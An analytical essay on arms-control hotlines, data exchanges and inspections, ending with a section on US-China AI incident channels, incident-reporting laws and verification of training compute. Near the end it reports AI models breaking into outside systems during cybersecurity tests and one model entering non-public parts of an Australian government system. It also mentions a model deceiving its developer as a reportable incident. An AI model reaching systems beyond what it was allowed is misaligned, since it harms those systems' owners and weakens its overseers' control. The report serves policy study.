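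The United States has had particular trouble reaching China. The two countries agreed in the late 1990s to set up a link between their presidents. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died, and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American officials tried repeatedly to reach Chinese leaders and got no response. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said it was "sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone" when very difficult issues arose. The two countries added a defence link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China declined Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

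### The India-Pakistan line in May 2025

India and Pakistan failed to use a military hotline in 2022, but the same line helped end four days of fighting in 2025. The line connects the officers who direct each army's operations. It dates from the early 1970s, and officers normally speak on it every week.

On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir in response to a massacre of tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India's director of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said he had tried to contact his Pakistani counterpart to explain the strikes, but that Pakistan had refused and told him to expect a severe response. The fighting grew to include drones, missiles and attacks on air bases. On the afternoon of 10 May the Pakistani director called Ghai, and they agreed to stop all military action from 5 p.m. Indian time that day. Each side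 accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held, and the two men spoke again on 12 May.

Accounts differ on how much the line contributed to the ceasefire. India said that the two armies agreed to it directly. Pakistan thanked the United States, whose vice-president and secretary of state had been calling leaders on both sides, and President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. Most likely, outside pressure and the risk of further losses made both governments willing to stop, and the line then let them agree quickly on a time, because the officers already spoke every week and didn't first have to arrange how to talk. But the same officers and equipment were available on 7 May, and the line achieved nothing then.

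### Why the effect is so hard to measure

Neither Washington nor Moscow has published a complete list of the times they used their hotline, so nobody can say whether the known cases are typical. Governments have some reason to release stories in which they behaved sensibly and to keep the others secret. Sources disagree even about when the hotline was first used in a crisis. Simon and Simon date the first use to June 1967, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* lists Kennedy's assassination in 1963 among the crises in which the superpowers used it.

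There is also nothing to compare the cases with, since nobody can observe how the Six-Day War would have gone without a hotline, and there have been too few crises for statistics to help much. Suppose that one crisis in ten leads to war without a hotline and one in twenty with it. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need more than 400 crises of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this halving of the risk.

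Countries' reasons for setting up hotlines can also bias estimates of whether hotlines work. The superpowers agreed on theirs in the same summer as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, when both leaders wanted to avoid another Cuban missile crisis. That wish alone could explain why they handled later crises more carefully. The United States and India set up a leaders' line in 2015 although, as Miller points out, they were on good terms and had no real history of crises with each other, so a study that counted peace between them as a success for hotlines would be badly misleading. The bias can also make hotlines look less effective than they are. Greece and Turkey agreed on a military line in 2020 during a confrontation in the eastern Mediterranean, and countries that create a link because they are close to fighting may still have more crises than countries that do not create one.

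Founders Pledge suggests experiments in which teams play through a nuclear crisis, with some teams randomly assigned a working channel and others none. It estimates that a game with 100 to 200 players would cost $25,000 to $50,000. These experiments would provide the missing comparison, though players who know they can't start a real war may behave differently from presidents.

No one has ever used a hotline to limit or end a nuclear war, so there is no evidence for the largest possible benefit of hotlines. Founders Pledge illustrates how large that benefit could be with a rough calculation. It assumes a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year and a 20 per cent chance that such a war escalates and kills a billion people. If a more robust hotline prevented one in every thousand of those escalations, the 20 per cent would fall to 19.98 per cent, and the hotline would save about 2,000 lives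 a year on average. The arithmetic is correct, but if false or threatening messages made escalation more likely by the same amount, the hotline would instead cause about 2,000 deaths a year. Founders Pledge is unsure whether the overall effect is good or bad.

### Does a channel need agreed habits of use?

Miller calls the hotline a desirable insurance policy. On this view, a link is worth having even if the two sides have agreed on little else, because it costs almost nothing and might help once. Simon and Simon put much more weight on shared expectations about who may use the link, when and in what spirit. Miller partly agrees, since he quotes a warning that hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end".

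The two views lead to different advice. If the equipment matters most, governments should install it and make it sturdy. If habits matter more, they should first agree on who must answer, how quickly, and what that person may say before consulting the leadership. They should also practise. The operators of the Washington-Moscow link have exchanged regular test messages since the beginning, which shows that the machines and operators are ready but doesn't commit a president to reply.

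Frequent use builds habits but makes each message less remarkable, so the right amount probably depends on the rank of the people using the line. Messages between leaders get some of their force from being rare, as the Soviet reaction to Carter's first message suggests. Lines between officers benefit from constant use. At one point American and Russian officers used their line over Syria up to ten or twelve times a day to keep their aircraft apart. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that such lines have neither solved nor tempered the war between Russia and Ukraine, but may still help to limit escalation between the nuclear powers. That is a more realistic aim for a hotline than stopping a war that one side has chosen.

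Chinese officials may have several reasons for treating these links differently. In 2023 the Chinese defence ministry said it had refused Austin's call because the United States had not created a "proper atmosphere" for dialogue. By that reasoning, a conversation is something to grant when relations are good, whereas American officials think it is most necessary when relations are bad. Chinese officials may also refuse to talk as a way to show anger.

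Some Chinese officers have also compared crisis arrangements to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. American ships and aircraft operate near China's coast far more than Chinese forces operate near America's, so a tool that makes encounters safer could also make it easier for the United States to continue its patrols. On this view, Beijing benefits from some uncertainty about how it will react. The argument assumes that American commanders become more cautious when they can't reach anyone on the Chinese side, but the patrols have continued anyway.

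A third explanation is that Chinese officers may not feel free to say anything to a foreign government until the top leadership has settled on a position, which can take many hours. In 2001 the leaders may also still have been finding out what had happened. If this is the main problem, the two governments could reduce it by agreeing in advance on a short holding reply, such as confirmation that a message has arrived and a time for the next contact. If China is withholding contact on purpose, a better procedure will not help much. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, and this matters for the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026.

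China has many hotlines with other countries, including South Korea, Vietnam and Japan, so it does not object to them in principle. After the balloon incident, Presidents Biden and Xi restored military contact between China and the United States by agreeing to reopen it when they met in November 2023. The two countries' defence ministers still did not speak until April 2024.

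## Whether data exchanges and inspections last

A hotline can go unused for years and still exist, but a data exchange or inspection system fails as soon as one side stops sending figures or letting inspectors in. The tools-first view relies on the claims that weak early versions of these systems grow into strong ones, as Baker argues from the nuclear treaties, and that the systems survive bad relations, so states don't have to start again when relations improve.

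### How inspectors check a declaration

Most of these systems begin with a declaration, in which a state lists what it has and where. Inspectors usually check only a sample of the list, since checking everything would cost too much and disrupt the sites. They choose the sample at random so the state cannot know which entries are safe to falsify.

Suppose a state declares N items and D of them are false, such as containers with the nuclear material missing. If inspectors examine n items at random and always recognise a false one, their chance of finding at least one is

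P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every item in the sample is genuine. With 50 declared items, 5 of them false and 10 inspected, the fraction is C(45, 10) / C(50, 10), or about 0.31, so the inspectors have a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one.

| False items among 50 declared | Items inspected | Chance of finding at least one |
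|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 92% |
| 5 | 22 | 95% |
| None, but 5 undeclared items elsewhere | 50 | 0% |

A small sample is likely to expose large-scale falsification but unlikely to catch a single false item. Inspectors therefore first decide how much missing material would matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. If each container holds 2 kilograms, a state would have to empty four to divert that much. It could instead take a little from many containers, which is harder to notice, so inspectors need accurate instruments as well as a big enough sample. Even with four emptied containers, if inspectors recognised a false item only four times in five, their chance of finding at least one would fall from 69 per cent to 59.

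The formula also misses anything the state left off its list, as the last row shows. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it held SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty had banned for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had not listed them in its 1987 declaration, and said it had handed them over before signing the treaty. Inspectors could have checked every missile on the Soviet list without learning about the ones in East Germany.

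Declarations can still make hidden items easier to find. Baker points out that a cheat who has to submit a detailed list must tell detailed lies. An inspector can disprove a base-by-base list of missiles by visiting one base, whereas disproving a national total requires knowledge of most of the bases. Some treaties also forbid missiles outside declared places, so one satellite picture of a missile elsewhere is evidence of a violation. False declarations can also contradict other records. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a large quantity of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration.

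### Nuclear safeguards

Safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to try to ensure that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. They began on a very small scale. A 1959 agreement covered uranium for one Japanese research reactor, and the agency's first general rules, in 1961, dealt only with small reactors. By 1968 it had added rules for large reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories. But inspectors still saw only the plants and materials that an agreement covered, so a state could run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one.

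The Non-Proliferation Treaty led to a much broader system. Under a model agreement that negotiators finished in 1971, a state without nuclear weapons declares all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the agency audits the accounts. The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should match what inspectors find on site.

New rules in 1971 widened the coverage of inspections but took away some of inspectors' access. The agency's founding statute had provided for access "at all times to all places", while the new rules confined routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. West Germany and Japan had pressed for such limits because they feared losing commercial secrets and because their competitors in countries with nuclear weapons would not face the same inspections.

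Iraq showed how much the 1971 system could miss. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, about twice a year and confirmed that the declared reactor fuel was there. They did not enter other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash plan to build one bomb from the inspected fuel. Inspectors came that November and found the fuel still in place. The agency discovered the full programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave its inspectors far greater powers.

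Reform followed quickly. In 1992 the agency's board asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The older rule normally required this only 180 days before nuclear material arrived (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, an IAEA report on Iran, 2026). In May 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which states also declare uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of centrifuges. It lets inspectors visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for particles of enriched uranium too small to see.

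This is a good example of a weak system becoming a strong one, but it took almost forty years, and the rules changed little from 1971 until the failure in Iraq came to light. The early system probably helped speed up the reform, since the agency already had trained inspectors, laboratories and legal agreements with most of the countries involved.

The reform was also optional for each state. About 140 have accepted the Additional Protocol, but Brazil and Egypt are among those that have not. Others have accepted it and later stopped applying it. Iran applied the protocol without ratifying it from December 2003 to February 2006, resumed under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped again in February 2021.

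### Missile treaties

| Agreement | Signed | Data each side declared | Inspections a year by each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 1972 | No agreed data base | None |
| SALT II | 1979 | Totals in ten categories | None |
| INF | 1987 | Numbers and locations | 20 at first, later 10, ending in 2001 |
| START I | 1991 | Numbers, locations and flight-test data | Up to 28 |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | None | None |
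| New START | 2010 | Numbers, locations and warheads deployed | 18 |

The 1972 agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers without stating how many the Soviet Union had. The Americans relied on their own intelligence for that number, and a Soviet general reportedly asked them not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

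By 1979, when SALT II was signed, the Soviet Union was willing to give figures. It declared 2,504 long-range missile launchers and bombers, and the United States declared 2,283. American intelligence already knew the Soviet total fairly well, so the main gain was agreement on what to count. Even so, the chief Soviet negotiator reportedly told his American counterpart that they had just repealed 400 years of Russian history. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing, so the treaty never took effect and the planned regular updates did not happen.

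The INF Treaty (1987) and START I (1991) added inspections. Both let inspectors live beside certain missile factories and check what came out. Under START I, the two sides also exchanged the data that missiles transmit during test flights, which helps to show how many warheads a new type of missile can release. Baker notes that the treaty banned attempts to deny the other side this data, except in 11 tests a year, when a party could encrypt it or store it in a capsule.

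Experience with data exchanges and inspections seems to help governments go further once they already want to. The biggest step came between 1979 and 1987, when no such system was running that could have built trust, and the obvious change in those years was Gorbachev's arrival. The step from 1987 to 1991 fits better with the idea that early systems produce later ones. The United States had set up an agency of inspectors for the INF Treaty, and the same agency later inspected for START I.

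The verification systems for missiles also shrank at times. The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had planned, although its ban on the missiles was permanent. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Continued inspections might not have caught that missile, because the resident inspectors had been watching a different factory. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification measures of its own and relied on those of START I, which expired on 5 December 2009, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). Neither side could inspect the other until New START took effect fourteen months later.

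New START allowed fewer inspections than START I, but they gave more useful information. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so counting launchers gave only an upper limit on the number deployed. New START limited the warheads actually deployed and let inspectors check them, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

### Systems that did not grow

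Some weak systems have stayed weak, and the ban on biological weapons is the clearest case. In 1986 its members agreed to send each other yearly declarations about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In most years since, fewer than half have done so. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol with inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would risk exposing the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

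The 1925 ban on using chemical weapons had no inspectors, but the 1993 convention came with a large inspection system that started work as soon as the treaty took effect in 1997. The United States and the Soviet Union had exchanged data on their stockpiles from 1989, and several governments had rehearsed inspections at chemical plants, so negotiators had some practice. That preparation took a few years, while nuclear safeguards needed decades. A long weak phase therefore looks neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong system.

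### Exchanging data before agreeing on a limit

In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, opened talks in Vienna on cutting their forces in central Europe. NATO wanted each side to cut to about 700,000 ground troops. In June 1976 the Warsaw Pact announced that it had 805,000 there, but NATO put the figure at about 960,000.

The difference mattered because the starting count determined how many soldiers each side would have to withdraw. The Warsaw Pact would have to withdraw about 105,000 by its own count but about 260,000 by NATO's, while NATO would withdraw about 90,000. Some of the gap came from definitions, such as whether to include soldiers doing work that civilians did in the West. The two sides argued about the gap for years without resolving it.

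In December 1985 NATO stopped insisting that the two sides agree on troop figures before any withdrawals. It proposed that the United States withdraw 5,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 11,500, after which both alliances would exchange data and accept 30 inspections a year. The Warsaw Pact objected to the inspections, and the talks closed in February 1989 with no agreement. The dispute over data was an obstacle, but removing it did not produce a deal. The Soviet side had more troops and would have lost that advantage under equal limits, a political problem that better counting could not have solved.

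In September 1986, after less than three years of talks in Stockholm that avoided the question of troop numbers, 35 states agreed on rules for announcing military exercises. A state had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers from all the others if it involved at least 17,000 troops. Each autumn it had to publish a calendar of the next year's exercises. A state that doubted what another was doing could demand an inspection, which the other could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. Inspectors would arrive within 36 hours and have 48 hours to look around.

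These rules were much easier to agree on than troop cuts because no country had to give up soldiers, and checking whether an exercise matched its announcement didn't require knowing an army's total size. The rules grew out of a weaker set from 1975, which asked for 21 days' notice of exercises above 25,000 troops and let each host decide whether to invite observers.

Politics also mattered in the Stockholm talks. The decisive Soviet concession came in August 1986, when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, flew to Stockholm and accepted inspections on Soviet soil. A year later American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk. But Gorbachev was also in power for the last four years of the Vienna talks, so the thaw alone does not explain why only the Stockholm talks succeeded. The comparison is imperfect, though, because in 1986 Gorbachev proposed new negotiations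 on forces across the whole of Europe, which made the Vienna talks less important to both alliances. The new negotiations opened in March 1989 and in twenty months produced a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft, which are easier to count than soldiers.

The exercise rules, which governments strengthened several times after 1986, worked less well as relations with Russia got worse. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise with 12,700 troops, below the 13,000 at which the updated rules required them to invite observers. NATO governments thought the real number was several times higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the rules to ask Russia to explain the forces near its border. Russia did not answer and invaded later that month.

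### New START

New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces, and its checks ran almost without a break for nine years. By early 2020, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, about six a day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. Full quotas over nine years would total 324 inspections, so both sides seem to have used nearly all of theirs. They kept this up after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, which is good evidence that an inspection system can survive a serious quarrel.

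The notifications went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which had exchanged more than 2,300 of them by 2012, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. In September 1987, three months before they signed the INF Treaty, the two governments had agreed to create these centers. The centers are a modest example of a tool that came slightly before the limits it later served.

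Ten of each side's 18 yearly visits were to bases with deployed weapons. The hosts told inspectors how many warheads each missile on the base carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. If one missile in ten across the whole force had carried more warheads than declared, even ten random checks a year would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding one within a year and a 96 per cent chance within three years.

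The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused. President Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, and Russia then stopped its data exchanges. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. Neither condition concerned how the inspections worked, so improving the tools could not have met them.

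In response, the United States stopped sharing its own updated figures in March 2023 and its notifications about missiles and launchers in June, which the US State Department (2025) called lawful countermeasures. It also stopped sending flight data from its missile tests, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). The United States retaliated because Russia would otherwise have received American data without providing its own. The drawback of a reciprocal system is that when one side drops out, the other tends to follow.

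Russia said that it would still keep to the treaty's limits, and American intelligence found no sign of a breakout. NTI's *The End of New START* adds that in three successive yearly reports the State Department could not confirm that Russia was respecting the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads each missile carries, so the loss of inspections did the most damage to the monitoring of warhead numbers.

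The limits outlasted the tools, which is awkward for the tools-first view. As far as anyone outside the two governments can tell, both countries stayed within their limits for three years without exchanging data on their forces. They may have held back because a build-up would be expensive, because satellites would reveal it, or because they feared the other's response. A defender of the tools could reply that nine years of inspections had given each side a detailed picture of the other's forces, which went out of date slowly.

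New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says the offer did not include verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States gave no formal answer and that President Trump said he wanted a better treaty. Six days after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Nobody had agreed on a successor by November, according to Perry World House (2026). The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen that month, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They declared that a nuclear war must never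 be fought, which gave inspectors nothing to check.

The ability to restart inspections may also be fading. The Federation of American Scientists points to budget cuts at the State Department and two other parts of the US government that would have to prepare and carry out a new agreement. Tools built in good years can be hard to use later if the people who ran them have left.

### What the rivals still exchange

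In a 1988 agreement that does not depend on New START, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, giving the date, launch area and landing area. The agreement has no expiry date, and in 2023 both governments said they would keep observing it. On the day New START expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko argued in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* that the practice should continue, which suggests he did not take it for granted. Neither government publishes a full record of the notices, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the two countries still notify each other of every launch.

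India and Pakistan have kept up a data exchange through even worse relations. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to swap lists of them every year. They have swapped the lists every 1 January since 1992, despite a war in 1999, a long military stand-off in 2001 and 2002, and the fighting of May 2025.

Both exchanges take little effort and protect the sender. A country that announces a missile test is less likely to frighten its rival into an attack, and one that lists a reactor makes it harder for an enemy to claim it hit the site by mistake. Neither exchange reveals much that is useful in a war. But India and Pakistan do not inspect the sites on the lists, so neither can be sure that the other's list is complete. The exchanges that last through bad relations may be the ones that require the least from the countries involved.

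### Inspectors in Iran

Iran accepted safeguards in 1974, and the agreement survived the revolution of 1979 and decades of hostility with the United States. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its obligations, and on the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. By the end of the month, the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

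Inspectors regained some access and then lost it again. Iran passed a law in July suspending cooperation, but in September it agreed with the agency in Cairo on how inspections could resume. By February 2026 inspectors had returned to every undamaged site at least once, according to PBS, but they did not get into the bombed ones. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the agency's board passed another resolution calling for information. The agency stopped all its inspections after further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026, and since then it has reported visits only to the Bushehr power station, in June and September.

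The most important loss concerns uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the bombing began, of which inspectors had verified all but 8. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for seventeen months. The agency can still buy satellite pictures, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but it cannot tell from them what the lorries were carrying.

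Iran has declared the new enrichment plant without saying exactly where it is. The IAEA does not know the plant's location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors need the location to take samples, so a declaration that omits it is of little more use than no declaration.

Iran and its critics disagree about what caused the breakdown. In September 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany argued in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no state can suspend its safeguards and that no safety problem was keeping inspectors out. The agency's board voted that month, 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*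 (2026) reports that Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential.

Iran understandably fears that reporting where its uranium is now would help anyone planning to bomb it, a severe case of the trade-off between transparency and security. But the attacks explain only part of the gaps in inspection, because Iran had been restricting the agency's access for years before them. In February 2021, more than four years before the first bombs fell, inspectors lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges. As a result, the agency did not know how many centrifuges Iran had even before the war, and it would still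 have to rebuild those records if every bombed site opened to inspectors tomorrow.

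## What is being built for AI, and in what order

Coordination tools for AI are at a much earlier stage than nuclear inspections. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents but had not said when it would start working. California required AI companies to report the most serious incidents, and New York was about to. Researchers had tested parts of a system that could show whether a company had done a very large training run. The United States and China had no agreement on how powerful an AI model either country may build.

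| Tool | Proposed | First working | Limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | September 2026 | No date announced | None |
| Incident reports from companies | 2024, in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed | January 2026, in California | None |
| Verification of training runs | 2023 | Parts tested, no complete system | None |

Whether the tools are early or late depends on the danger. AI models were breaking into real computer systems by the summer of 2026, so tools for handling that danger came after it. AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field did not exist in December 2026, so the same tools may still be early for whatever dangers it brings.

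The United States and China have agreed on one narrow rule about the use of AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government gained a way to check that the other was complying.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but the talks did not become regular. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

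That summer, several AI companies disclosed accidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins.

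On the weekend of 19 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that American officials proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the AI part of these trade talks a first dialogue, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). Trump and Xi endorsed the channel a few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

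The summer's incidents may well have helped, since American officials proposed the alerts within two weeks of Anthropic's last disclosure. But the two leaders had decided to talk about AI before any of those disclosures.

The two governments published slightly different accounts of what they had agreed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, refers to AI throughout. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

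Most researchers use "super intelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, and no such system exists. A government that wanted to keep an embarrassing accident quiet could therefore say that it did not involve super intelligence. The difference may not matter, though, because Trump uses the term as a new name for AI in general.

### What the governments had settled by November

The two governments had published very little about how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China-US AI talks in November will discuss") is by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two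 sides had left the specifics for November because time had been very short. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the governments to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one of them failed to report.

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson suggested asking the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In a speech released on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would carry prompt notice of serious incidents, but EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) found that the speech gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*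 (2026) reported that the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what the recipient should do after a warning.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not describe them. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists those restrictions among the remaining disputes.

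It is unclear whether the Shenzhen conversation was the promised November exchange. Five days later, the Chinese news outlet Caixin published Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next"), in which a photo caption still described the next round as due that month. As far as the public record shows, triggers, operators and response times were still undecided.

American officials are also trying to keep the channel from leading to limits on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).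 Eisenhower wanted inspection to lead to disarmament, but this White House seems to want only the alerts. Lonergan classes the channel as a confidence-building measure because it would neither slow AI development nor allow any verification.

### What an alert could achieve

An alert could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this could happen because the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

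Suppose Chinese officials find an American model in a Chinese network and at first think an accident and an attack equally likely. If the United States reports 80 per cent of real accidents and falsely reports 20 per cent of its attacks as accidents, a report raises the chance of an accident to 80 per cent, and the absence of a report lowers it to 20 per cent. If the United States reported attacks as accidents as often as it reported real accidents, the officials would learn nothing from a report.

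The example also shows a risk that, once both sides expect alerts, a government's silence will look suspicious even if it simply doesn't know about the accident. Private companies run most advanced AI models, so the US government depends on those companies to notice and report problems.

### How governments find out about incidents

| Rule or promise | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting |
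|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| European Union, code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signed on 9 November 2026 | None |

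California defines a critical incident narrowly. The definition covers stolen model weights or loss of control if someone is injured or killed, and harm from a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The summer's break-ins probably fell outside this definition, because nobody is known to have been hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. But another government might mistake such a break-in for an attack.

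The deadlines also suit regulators better than crisis managers. California's general rule gives a company 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's emergency office, which may but need not pass the report to the federal government. New York's rule covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them three days (*The Paypers*, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Companies can contact the federal government sooner, and in an emergency they probably would.

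China's government may hear about some incidents faster than the US government does. Under cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025, most network operators in China have about four hours to report a serious incident. The rules would cover an AI model that broke into a Chinese network, though they were not written for AI. If the two governments agreed on a one-day deadline for alerts, the US might have to change its own rules to be sure of meeting it.

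Six countries and ten companies promised in the Paris Call to share alerts about serious incidents. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. The promised alerts would fill a gap, because a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia in that case.

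### How to show that a large training run took place

Governments can learn from incident reports what has already gone wrong. Under an agreement to limit AI development, they would also need a way to check what companies are building. Most proposals start from compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per weight (an adjustable value in the model) for each word or word fragment it is trained on. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 33 trillion fragments therefore needs about 10^26 operations.

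Yonadav Shavit set out the first detailed system for verifying compliance with rules on large AI training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). These runs need thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Shavit's system combines a register of chips with records stored on the chips themselves, and later proposals add evidence from data centres.

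The register would begin at the factory, where the manufacturer would give each chip an identity that is hard to copy and record its first buyer. Later owners would report sales and locations. Inspectors would then visit data centres and check a random sample of the listed chips. If 1 per cent of the chips on the list were missing, checking 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. As with missiles, checking the sample would not detect chips that were never on the list, such as those a country makes in secret.

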